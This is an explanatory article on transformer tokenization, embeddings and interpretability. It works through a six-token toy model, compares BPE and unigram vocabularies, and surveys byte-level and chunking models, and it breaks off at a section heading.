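# How Transformers Turn Text and Images into Vectors, and How Much of the Process People Can Read

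## How text and images become numbers, and what counts as readable

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. It takes in a sequence of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and puts out a new sequence of the same length. Most large language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. A decoder-only model works through text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

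A transformer works on vectors, so text and images must first be converted into them. The conversion has several stages. Some are easy for a person to read and others are nearly opaque, and part of the difficulty is that "readable" can mean three different things.

### From characters to a prediction

A computer stores each character of text as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A program called a *tokenizer* splits the string of bytes into *tokens*. Each token is a string from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*, which an algorithm compiled beforehand from strings that occur often in a large body of text. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). A token's number in the list is its *token ID*, which identifies the token but doesn't measure anything about it.

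The model replaces each ID with an *embedding*, a learned vector that stands for that token, stored in a table called the *embedding matrix* with one row per vocabulary entry. A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 layers or more. A second table, the *unembedding matrix*, turns the last vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

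*Transformers*, a chapter of an MIT computer vision textbook, describes how a program turns an image into vectors. The program cuts the image into small squares called patches, lists each patch's pixel values, and multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector. In a typical model that handles both images and text, an image encoder then processes these vectors, and a small network called the connector maps them into the language model's vector space, where they join the text tokens in the sequence.

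### A toy model with six tokens

The whole text path fits on a page if the model is small enough. Take the text "cats drink". Its ten characters are the bytes 99, 97, 116, 115, 32, 100, 114, 105, 110 and 107. Those numbers are real. Everything from here on is invented, including the vocabulary:

| Token ID | Token | Embedding (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "cat" | (2, 0, 1) |
| 1 | "dog" | (2, 0, −1) |
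| 2 | "s" | (1, −1, 0) |
| 3 | " drink" | (1, 1, 0) |
| 4 | " milk" | (0, 2, 1) |
| 5 | " water" | (0, 2, −1) |

The toy tokenizer cuts the text into "cat", "s" and " drink", with the space attached to the front of the last token, as is common in English. The IDs are 0, 2 and 3, and the three embeddings are the matching rows of the embedding matrix. The embedding matrices of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each hold more than a billion numbers. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) lists about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers for Llama and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 for Gemma.

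Two operations compare vectors. The *dot product* multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. For "cat" and "dog" that is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), so it depends only on direction and ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0.6 for "cat" and "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and " milk", and −0.2 for "dog" and " milk".

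*Matrix multiplication* turns one vector into another: each entry of the new vector is the dot product of the old one with a column of the matrix. Nearly every learned step in a transformer contains one. The toy needs this matrix shortly:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying (2, 0, 1) by it gives (2, 0, 0). The matrix copies the first two numbers and drops the third.

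*Attention* is the step that mixes vectors from different positions. At each position it computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones. Three learned matrices turn every position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weights come from the dot product of the current query with each key, divided by the square root of the length of those vectors, and the sum runs over the values:

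output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

*Softmax* raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Real models run several such heads side by side in each layer, but the toy has only one. Its queries and keys are the vectors themselves, it doesn't divide the scores before softmax, and its value matrix is the one above that drops the third number. At " drink", the scores for "cat", "s" and " drink" are 2, 0 and 2. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and the weighted sum of the values is (1.47, 0.40, 0).

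An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron; also "feedforward layer") changes each position's vector without using any other position's vector. Jurafsky and Martin write it as ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The original transformer had 2,048 units in the middle of each MLP layer. The toy has one. If the vector's second number is positive, the layer multiplies (−2, 0, 1) by that number and adds the result to the vector.

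"Adds" is the important word. Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the state after any layer as the initial vector plus every update so far. The toy's single layer does this at all three positions:

| Position | Embedding | Attention adds | MLP adds | Hidden state |
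|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 1) |
| "s" | (1, −1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2.5, −1.5, 0) |
| " drink" | (1, 1, 0) | (1.47, 0.40, 0) | (−2.81, 0, 1.40) | (−0.34, 1.40, 1.40) |

The *hidden state* is the vector at one position after a given layer. (The toy leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization, and also any record of word order. Modern models typically bring in word order by adjusting the queries and keys inside attention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note.)

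To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix. Jurafsky and Martin say this matrix is commonly the transpose of the embedding matrix, and the toy example uses the transpose too. Each score, or *logit*, is then the dot product of the last hidden state, (−0.34, 1.40, 1.40), with one row of the vocabulary table. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

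| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| " milk" | 4.21 | 87.9% |
| " water" | 1.40 | 5.3% |
| " drink" | 1.06 | 3.8% |
| "cat" | 0.72 | 2.7% |
| "s" | −1.75 | 0.2% |
| "dog" | −2.09 | 0.2% |

So the toy most likely continues "cats drink" with " milk".

### Three senses of "readable"

Saying that "cat" is readable in this model could mean that the input can be recovered, that a person can say what the item stands for, or that a person can say how the model uses it. Even in a model with six tokens, some of these can be true while others are false.

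The input is easy to recover from tokens. ID 0 always means "cat", and joining the three tokens gives back "cats drink". Recovery from embeddings is almost as easy, since it only requires finding the matching row. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation as recovery. A vector h represents an input s if a chosen readout method π recovers s from h, or π(h) = s.

Whether a token can be recovered from a vector depends heavily on the method. One method picks the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the vector. At the toy's third position, this returns " drink" before the layer, with a similarity of 1. After the layer it returns " milk" (0.93, against 0.37 for " drink"), a token that was never in the text. Another method might do better, so one failed attempt at recovery is weak evidence that the information has gone. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026)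 defines a vector as *encoding* a property if the two are statistically dependent, whatever the readout, while whether the property is *decodable* also depends on the family of readouts and the error allowed.

Sometimes information really is lost, at least from one vector. The toy model's last hidden state is the same for "cats drink" and "dogs drink", so no method could recover the animal from that vector alone. The vector at the first position still identifies the animal, since it is (4, 0, 1) for "cat" and (4, 0, −1) for "dog".

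Saying what an item stands for is a separate matter from recovering it exactly. Any reader of English can say what "cat" stands for, but the token "s" is harder because it marks a plural in "cats" and a verb ending in "drinks", and the toy has one row for both. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. Its activity carries information about all three, so correlation alone can't establish which one it stands for.

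Baker and colleagues separate four things that people conflate when they speak of a representation: that a state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that its format is usable by later processing, and that the system actually uses it. The first is close to recovery and the last is close to use. Their list doesn't include a person's ability to name the item. That ability is different from usable format, which concerns only what the rest of the system can process.

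The toy was built to mislead readers about use. The third number in its embeddings is positive for "cat" and " milk" and negative for "dog" and " water", but it doesn't carry the animal's identity into the prediction. Replacing "cat" with "dog" leaves the probability of " milk" at exactly 87.9%, because the value matrix drops the third number before anything from the first position reaches the last one. Anyone who inspected the embedding table would probably conclude instead that the model predicts " milk" because the text mentions cats. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines use by this kind of intervention. Under its definition, a classifier uses a property if forcing the property to a different value changes the distribution of its outputs. The paper also states as a proposition that decodability does not imply use, as in the toy, where the animal is perfectly decodable but does not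 affect the prediction after " drink".

In this model, deleting "cat" raises the probability of " milk" to 96.4%. The attention weights must sum to 1, so any weight on "cat" reduces the share left for the other tokens. The weight on " drink" is 0.47 with "cat" present and 0.88 without it. The token " drink" supplies the second number, which feeds the MLP unit and raises the probability of " milk". Deleting the "s" also changes the probability of " milk", to about 91%.

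The toy model responds to the presence of an animal but ignores which one, so a swap test alone would suggest that it doesn't use "cat", while a deletion test alone would suggest that it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role for this reason. Deleting "cat" changes the output, which establishes its relevance. Only tracing the arithmetic showed its role, which is to draw attention weight away from " drink". That is much harder to do in a real network. The paper also describes a further problem with interventions. After researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect mixes the head's contribution with that compensation. The paper also cites experiments in which trained models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require,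 so the gap between what can be decoded and what is used also exists outside the toy model.

Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on the task. After "cat" alone, the toy model gives a second "cat" a probability of 87% and "dog" 12%. After "dog" alone, the two probabilities are swapped. The same number that had no effect on the prediction after " drink" determines this one. Under the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's definition, a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, so they explain less. For someone checking a model, the narrower claim seems safer, since a test on one task is little evidence about the others.

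A text token always passes the recovery test, often passes the meaning test and may well fail the use test, so it can reasonably be called *semi-interpretable*. The term also fits much of what happens in a transformer, though which tests are passed, and what each test checks, change from stage to stage.

| Stage | Can the input be recovered? | Can a person say what an item stands for? | Can a person say how the model uses it? |
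|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and token IDs | Do the tokens always join up into the exact original text? | What does a fragment like "s" stand for? | Does the place of the cut change what the model can do with a word? |
| Embeddings | Does every row lead back to one token? | Do neighbouring rows have related meanings? | What does the model do with a row that training hardly touched? |
| Patches and visual tokens | How much of the picture survives the encoder and the connector? | Can anyone name what a single visual token stands for? | Which visual tokens change the answer? |
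| Hidden states | Can the exact prompt be rebuilt from a middle layer? | Does one number, or one direction, have a meaning of its own? | If a method labels a hidden state with a word, does the model use what the word describes? |

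## Building a vocabulary and cutting text into tokens

The toy model came with its six tokens already chosen. Most large language models get theirs from a method called byte pair encoding (BPE), which has five steps:

1. Convert the text to bytes under UTF-8, the usual standard for storing characters. "e" takes one byte (101), "é" takes two (195 and 169), and a Chinese character normally takes three. Only 256 byte values exist, so a vocabulary that starts with all of them can spell any text.
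2. Split the text into pieces by a fixed pattern, mostly at spaces and punctuation. No token can extend from one piece into the next.
3. Learn the merges. Find the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often inside the pieces, join them into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.
4. Assign the IDs, usually in the order in which the tokens joined the list.
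5. Add special tokens, which mark events such as the end of a document or the start of a user's turn in a chat.

(Many programs split first and convert second. The result is the same.)

*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports that without the splitting pattern, BPE often produces tokens that combine the end of one word with the start of the next. Splitting also reduces the work of counting, because the program can store each distinct word once with its frequency instead of keeping the whole text. The pattern also determines how the tokenizer splits numbers. For example, the tokenizer in *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a paper on a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model, cuts the identifier "CVE-2021-44228" into "CVE", "-", "2021", "-" and "44228", so a person can still see the year.

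Developers add special tokens to the vocabulary by hand, since the merging step never produces them. OpenAI built the tokenizer for its gpt-oss models by adding tokens for a chat format to GPT-4o's tokenizer, for a total of 201,088 tokens. Tokenizer software normally prevents text typed by a user from becoming a special token, because the user could otherwise fake the end of a turn.

Philip Gage published byte pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress data. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation. Translation systems at the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and needed a separate dictionary for everything else. Cutting rare words into smaller units raised scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with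 human translations, by up to 1.1 points for English to German and 1.3 for English to Russian. This version started from characters, so a character that never occurred in the training text had no token. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) removed that problem by starting from bytes. Its vocabulary of 50,257 entries consists of 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging and one special token.

### Byte pair encoding by hand

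Sennrich and colleagues give a short program that learns merges from a corpus of four distinct words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Each word ends in a mark, written here as "·", which shows where the spaces go when the tokens are rejoined. The toy model instead kept the space at the front of the token, as in " drink". The program starts with single characters, which for these letters is the same as starting with bytes.

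To count a pair, the program adds up the frequencies of the words that contain it. "e s" occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9.

| Pair | Words that contain it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| e s, s t, t · | newest, widest | 9 each |
| w e | lower, newest | 8 |
| l o, o w | low, lower | 7 each |
| n e, e w | newest | 6 each |
| w · | low | 5 |
| w i, i d, d e | widest | 3 each |
| e r, r · | lower | 2 each |

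Three pairs tie at 9. The program takes the one it counted first, "e s", joins it everywhere, and counts again, because joining one pair can change the counts of others. For example, "w e" appeared 8 times, but 6 of those were in "newest", where the "e" is now part of "es", so its count drops to 2.

| Merge | New token | Count | Tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 95 |
| e + s | es | 9 | 86 |
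| es + t | est | 9 | 77 |
| est + · | est· | 9 | 68 |
| l + o | lo | 7 | 61 |
| lo + w | low | 7 | 54 |

Each merge shortens the corpus by one token per occurrence of the pair, which is why the algorithm picks the most frequent pair. The vocabulary now has 16 entries, consisting of eleven characters (including the mark) and five merged tokens. If the IDs start at 0 and follow the order in which entries were added, "est·" is 13 and "low" is 15.

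The word "lowest" isn't in the corpus. To encode it, the tokenizer splits it into characters and carries out the five merges in the order in which the program learned them:

l o w e s t · → l o w es t · → l o w est · → l o w est· → lo w est· → low est·

The result is two tokens, with the IDs 15 and 13.

Learning the merges happens once and requires counts over the whole corpus. To cut text, the tokenizer goes down the finished list in order and carries out each merge that fits, without counting anything. Because the order affects the cuts, a person checking a tokenizer by hand needs the merge list as well as the vocabulary. The program in the paper runs for ten merges, and the other five produce "ne", "new", "newest·", "low·" and "wi". With all ten, "nest" becomes "n" and "est·", because the merges that build "est·" come before the one that builds "ne". Taking the longest matching entry from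 the left would instead give "ne", "s", "t" and "·".

The split of "lowest" into "low" and "est·" comes only from the counts, even though it matches the grammar. After ten merges, "widest" is "wi", "d" and "est·", but "newest" is a single token with no separate superlative ending, because it was twice as common.

BPE also leaves unused tokens in the vocabulary. After five merges, seven of the 16 entries ("l", "o", "s", "t", "es", "est" and "lo") no longer occur in the encoded corpus because longer tokens have absorbed every instance. Sennrich and colleagues found a real example, "safeguar", which always merged into "safeguard". Some under-trained tokens arise this way.

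### The unigram method

The main alternative starts with far too many pieces and removes most of them. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gave every piece a probability and treated the pieces of a text as independent, so the probability of a split is a product:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokenizer picks the split with the highest product of piece probabilities. A six-letter word has 32 possible splits, and each further letter doubles the number, so trying them all is impractical for long strings. The Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, avoids this by finding the best split of each prefix from the best splits of shorter prefixes. As an invented example, suppose that every single letter has a probability of 0.02 and that the longer pieces are "low" (0.1), "lowe" (0.01), "es" (0.03), "st" (0.05) and "est" (0.08).

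| Prefix | Last piece of its best split | Probability of that split |
|---|---|---|
| l | l | 0.02 |
| lo | o | 0.0004 |
| low | low | 0.1 |
| lowe | lowe | 0.01 |
| lowes | es | 0.003 |
| lowest | est | 0.008 |

For the last row, the tokenizer compares "lowes" plus "t" (0.003 × 0.02 = 0.00006), "lowe" plus "st" (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005) and "low" plus "est" (0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008). The third scores highest, so the tokenizer works backwards from "est" as the last piece. That leaves "low", whose best split is "low" itself. The best choice for the first four letters was "lowe", which isn't in the final split, so a tokenizer that fixed its split after four letters would have missed the best one.

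To build the list, Kudo starts with all characters plus the most frequent substrings of the corpus. The program estimates the pieces' probabilities with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating how often each piece occurs, averaged over all possible splits, and resetting the probabilities to match. Then, for each piece, it computes how much the probability of the corpus would fall if that piece were removed. It keeps, say, the most useful 80%, always including the single characters, and repeats the process. At that rate, a million candidates shrink to fewer than 32,000 in 16 rounds.

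In the example, removing "est" would reduce the probability of the best split of "lowest" from 0.008 to 0.0005, while removing "es" would leave the best split unchanged. So this method tends to drop pieces like "es", whereas BPE keeps them after using them to build longer tokens.

Kudo's own argument for the unigram method was that it can supply several splits of the same text, each with a probability. "Hello world" might enter training once as "Hell", "o", " world" and another time as "H", "ello", " world". Translation models trained on such random splits improved consistently, especially when training data was scarce. Without the random splits, unigram and BPE scored almost the same. BPE is simpler because it needs no probabilities or search and always splits a given text the same way. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) criticizes Kudo's procedure as complicated and incompatible with ordinary BPE, and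 gets a similar variety by skipping merges at random.

Random splits make the input harder for people to read, because the same word no longer corresponds to one sequence of IDs during training. The unigram method doesn't require random splits, and it is still in use. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, uses it for a vocabulary of 50,048 tokens.

### How large the vocabulary should be

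A larger vocabulary shortens sequences but adds parameters. With 128,000 entries and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the embedding matrix has 128,000 × 4,096 = 524,288,000 parameters. If the unembedding matrix is a separate table of the same size, the two together have about 1.05 billion parameters, or 13% of a model with 8 billion.

The vocabulary takes up a larger share of the parameters in small models. VectraYX-Nano, which has only 42 million parameters, uses 16,384 entries of 512 numbers each. These make up about 20% of the model, and doubling the vocabulary would have raised the share to about 33%. MoganBert-TR uses 50,000 entries because increasing the list to 64,000 reduced the average only from 1.568 tokens per word to 1.527, a saving of under 3%, while adding about 10.7 million parameters.

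*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made the embedding table four times as large from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which raised the average token size from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes. The same text therefore takes about 16% fewer tokens. Because attention compares every token with all earlier ones, the number of comparisons falls by about 29%.

But Liu and colleagues found that BPE's gains from a larger vocabulary flatten out at around 50,000 entries on mostly English text. With 200,000 entries, a token covers 4.45 bytes on average. If no token can cross a space, even an unlimited vocabulary couldn't raise that average above 4.68 bytes, the average length of a word in their test text.

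Vocabulary size affects how well a model learns, as well as how long its sequences are. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) cites a scaling law under which the best vocabulary size grows with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large would need twice as many entries. The law predicts an optimum of roughly 150,000 entries or more for models above 7 billion parameters. The paper's own experiments stop at 2.3 billion parameters and use English tokenizers, so the prediction is fairly weak evidence about the largest models.

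Developers have moved towards larger vocabularies. Most of the sizes below come from a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), and the rounded figures for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 come from Serret.

| Model | Released | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2022 | 50,272 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | about 128,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 151,936 (up to 3B) or 152,064 (7B and larger) |
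| Gemma 3 | 2025 | about 262,000 |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 201,088 |

A published vocabulary size can include rows that stand for no text. Graphics processors work more efficiently with sizes that are multiples of certain numbers, such as 64, which is why MoganBert-TR has 50,048 entries, the first multiple of 64 above 50,000. The 128-row difference between the two sizes for Qwen2.5 looks like padding of this kind.

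Companies with closed models often publish less about their tokenizers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it announced a new tokenizer but didn't give its vocabulary size. The same input can take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens, so a text that used to cost $5 to process as input may now cost up to $6.75.

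Anthropic describes the extra tokens as a tradeoff for better text processing. It also says that total token use, including the model's output, improved on an internal coding test. The announcement doesn't explain how the tokenizer changed, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the new tokens are easier to read. Token counts from earlier Claude models don't carry over, and Anthropic recommends measuring the difference on real traffic.

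### Tokens that cross spaces

Letting tokens cross spaces can improve compression, but doing so from the start gives poor results because BPE then makes bad early merges. SuperBPE, a method by Liu and colleagues, first learns ordinary tokens up to a chosen vocabulary size, then stops splitting at spaces so that frequent phrases can become tokens. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens under BPE and 7 under SuperBPE. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, SuperBPE tokens average up to 6.63 bytes.

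Liu and colleagues trained two models, one with BPE and one with SuperBPE, each with 8 billion parameters, the same vocabulary size and the same training compute. Over 30 tasks, the SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% and the BPE model 39.8%, and the SuperBPE model needed 27% less compute to run. It did worse on a few tasks, most clearly on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage (70.6% against 77.0%).

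The comparison holds compute equal, but the SuperBPE model trained on about 41% more text, going by the number of training steps, because it had fewer tokens to process per page. Some of the gain probably comes from that extra text. The gain is still real for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that phrases are better units for the model to work with.

The two models were also almost equal on *bits per byte*, the number of bits that a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes (0.7482 for SuperBPE and 0.7465 for BPE, where lower is better). Researchers often use this measure to compare models with different tokenizers, on the assumption that it is neutral between them. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that it isn't. A model that has learned nothing gives all V tokens the same probability, so every token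 costs log₂ V bits, and

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte and raises the number of bits per token, and the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries. Two untrained models with the BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers of Liu and colleagues differ by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than the total score of either trained model. Schaeffer and Koyejo also analysed 85 versions of one network, each with a different tokenizer, and found that bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four benchmarks. Task results are therefore better evidence of a tokenizer's quality than a small difference in bits per byte.

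Learning tokens that span spaces used to be slow because the program could no longer reduce the text to a list of words. In *Faster Superword Tokenization*, Schmidt and Tanner (2026) sped it up more than 600-fold, to about ten minutes for a gigabyte of text. They also found that SuperBPE ends up with nearly the same tokens as BoundlessBPE, a similar method that joins only whole words. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that a 262,144-entry vocabulary needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer in 172 of the 204 languages.

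Tokens that span several words are only sometimes easier for a person to interpret than single words. " by accident" and " in the long run" are easier to explain than their separate words, because each phrase has its own meaning. But SuperBPE's list also contains " position of the" and " reached a", which are there only because they are frequent. Someone who searches a model's input for the ID of " way" will also miss every " by the way", because that phrase has its own ID. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), 41,038 of the 131,072 entries came from joining whole words.

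### Models that read bytes

A model can also read bytes directly, without a learned vocabulary. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that no leading language model did so as of December 2025. The obstacle is that a token usually covers about four bytes, so a byte model has about four times as many positions to process.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off with otherwise fairly standard transformers. With the same number of parameters, the byte models predicted text better than models with a 49,152-token vocabulary, but with the same training compute they did worse. The bias in bits per byte can hardly explain the byte models' lead, because it works against them. A byte model that guesses at random scores 8 bits per byte, while the token model scores only about 3.9. Extra computation explains much of the lead, since most of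 the gap closed when Wang and colleagues ran the token model's layers four times.

Bytes help most with spelling. On CUTE, a benchmark that asks models to manipulate letters and words, the byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 99.9%, while its token counterpart scored 80.8%. The byte model was also better at reading text in images, scoring 42.4% against 34.7% on the OCRBench benchmark.

A person can recover the units of a byte model exactly but learns almost nothing from them, since the byte for "e" shows only that there is an "e". Something like words reappears inside the model. Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, and in the middle layers the attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words. When they replaced the hidden states in each stretch of about four bytes with their average, in seven of the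 28 layers, the byte model's performance stayed close to normal. The same treatment badly damaged the token model in almost every range of layers. The byte model therefore groups bytes itself, but finding the groups takes an experiment because there is no list to look them up in.

### Chunks in place of tokens

Other byte models explicitly group the bytes into chunks. A small network reads the bytes and produces one vector per chunk, a large transformer processes these vectors, and another small network turns the output back into bytes. The large transformer does most of the computation, so the total compute depends mainly on the number of chunks. These models differ in how they place the chunk boundaries.

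The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues built at Meta, starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. A separate small model assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next byte v, and the measure of difficulty is the entropy:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

If one byte is certain, H is 0. If four bytes are equally likely, H is 2 bits. A new chunk begins when H exceeds a threshold. In a sentence that mentions George R.R. Martin, "G" is one chunk and "eorge R.R. Martin" is the next, because the rest of the name is easy to guess after its first two letters. At 8 billion parameters and equal training compute, BLT matched Llama 3. It could also run on up to 50% less compute, with small losses in quality.

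H-Net, by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns the boundaries together with everything else. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes, after multiplying each by a learned matrix, and computes

boundary score = ½ (1 − cosine similarity)

A new chunk begins where the score is at least 0.5, which happens when the similarity is zero or negative. If the similarity is 0.6, as it is for "cat" and "dog" in the toy model, the score is 0.2 and the chunk continues. If the similarity is −0.2, the score is 0.6 and a new chunk begins. A two-level H-Net then groups these chunks into larger ones in the same way.

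Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of grouping with the same training text and nearly the same compute. These are average accuracies over seven tasks, for the smaller of the two scales that they tested:

| Units that the main network processes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single bytes (plain transformer) | 44.1% |
| A chunk every six bytes | 51.6% |
| BPE tokens | 53.3% |
| A chunk at every space | 53.4% |
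| Learned chunks, one level | 53.6% |
| Learned chunks, two levels | 55.5% |

At the larger scale, two levels of learned chunks reached 58.2%, against 55.5% for BPE tokens. Learning the boundaries gains very little over cutting at spaces until the second level is added. The BPE tokens came from GPT-2's tokenizer, which had about 50,000 entries, so the results don't show how H-Net would do against a current vocabulary or SuperBPE.

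Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo, a byte model, by converting an existing token model, Olmo 3 7B, for less than 1% of a typical training budget. Bolmo scored 75.1% on character tasks, against 56.0% for Olmo 3. Its training data included spelling exercises, but it still beat Olmo 3 when Olmo 3 received the same extra training. Bolmo was slightly better at code (40.7% against 39.5%) but worse at mathematics (48.9% against 55.3%). Reading bytes doesn't guarantee good spelling. The 7-billion-parameter BLT also reads bytes, but it scored only 49.3% on the same character tasks, below Olmo 3.

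BPE can look ahead in the text before deciding where a token ends, but a model that writes one byte at a time can't. With the five merges above, the unfinished word "lowes" ends in the token "es", but adding a "t" changes that token to "est". BLT and H-Net therefore place chunk boundaries using only the text so far. Bolmo's boundary predictor sees one byte ahead while it reads a prompt, and it quickly learned to reproduce the old tokenizer's cuts with over 99% accuracy. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) describes a related problem. In the middle of a chunk, the large transformer's latest available output comes from an earlier point in the text, and it becomes more out of date as the chunk gets longer.

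People can often tell what a chunk stands for. A one-level H-Net places most boundaries at spaces, and a second level produces units such as "the backbone" and "such as". But a chunk has no ID or row in an embedding matrix. A network computes its vector from the bytes and their context, so the same word can have different vectors or boundaries in two sentences. People can print a token model's whole vocabulary before giving it any text, but BLT and H-Net create chunks only when they process a text.

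## What a list of tokens shows and hides

Anyone with a model's tokenizer can print the model's full text input as a list of token IDs, each with its string. The list reliably records the text, but it is easy to misread because the strings look like ordinary text in small pieces. They give a poor idea of the information the model has to work with.

### What decoding guarantees

To decode a list, a program looks up the bytes of each token, joins them in order and reads the result as UTF-8. With a byte-based tokenizer, this gives back the original text exactly, including the spaces. A reader can test this by encoding a text, decoding the tokens and comparing the output with the original byte by byte.

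If the decoded text differs from the original, the usual reason is *normalization*, changes that some tokenizers make to the text before splitting it. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows two spellings of "é" that look the same on screen: one character (bytes 195 and 169), or an "e" followed by a separate accent (101, 204 and 129). A rule called NFC converts the second spelling into the first, so decoding returns the short form even if the author typed the long one. *Tokenizer ablations*, a collection of 220 language models for comparing tokenizers, includes some tokenizers that apply NFC and others that don't, so anyone checking for this has to read each tokenizer's settings. BERT-base-uncased, an older Google model, also converts everything to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" give the same tokens and decoding can't recover which one the author wrote.

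The guarantee applies only to the whole list, since a single token may hold only part of a character. It also applies only when starting from text. Decoding a list of IDs and encoding the resulting text may produce a different list, because several lists can decode to the same text.

### Spaces, capitals and word parts

GPT-2's published vocabulary has four entries for what most readers would call one word:

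| String | Token ID |
|---|---|
| "the" | 1169 |
| " the" | 262 |
| "The" | 464 |
| " The" | 383 |

Many tools print the leading space as "Ġ", so " the" appears as "Ġthe". A search for its ID, 262, finds the word in the middle of a sentence but misses it after an opening quotation mark, where no space precedes it. The ID numbers don't show that "the", " the", "The" and " The" are forms of the same word.

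A leading space can also change the number of tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, has a single token for " strawberry", but at the start of a text it splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry".

Spaces at the end of a prompt cause trouble for the same reason. If the vocabulary contains " milk" with its space, the prompt "cats drink " already includes the space that belongs to the natural next token. The model must continue with a token that has no leading space, and such tokens rarely appeared in that position during training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes prompts that end partway through a token as a continuing problem for leading models.

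Tokenizers split words based on how often strings of characters appear in the text they learned from, so the pieces often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. In GPT-2, " dictionary" is one token, but " dictionaries" is " diction" plus "aries". The two words share no token, and " diction" is a real word with a different meaning. Splits also vary between tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes anywhere from 4 tokens in the Fuyu model to 9 in early Llama models. A strange split mostly reflects the text that one tokenizer learned from, so it is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the word.

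### Characters cut into bytes

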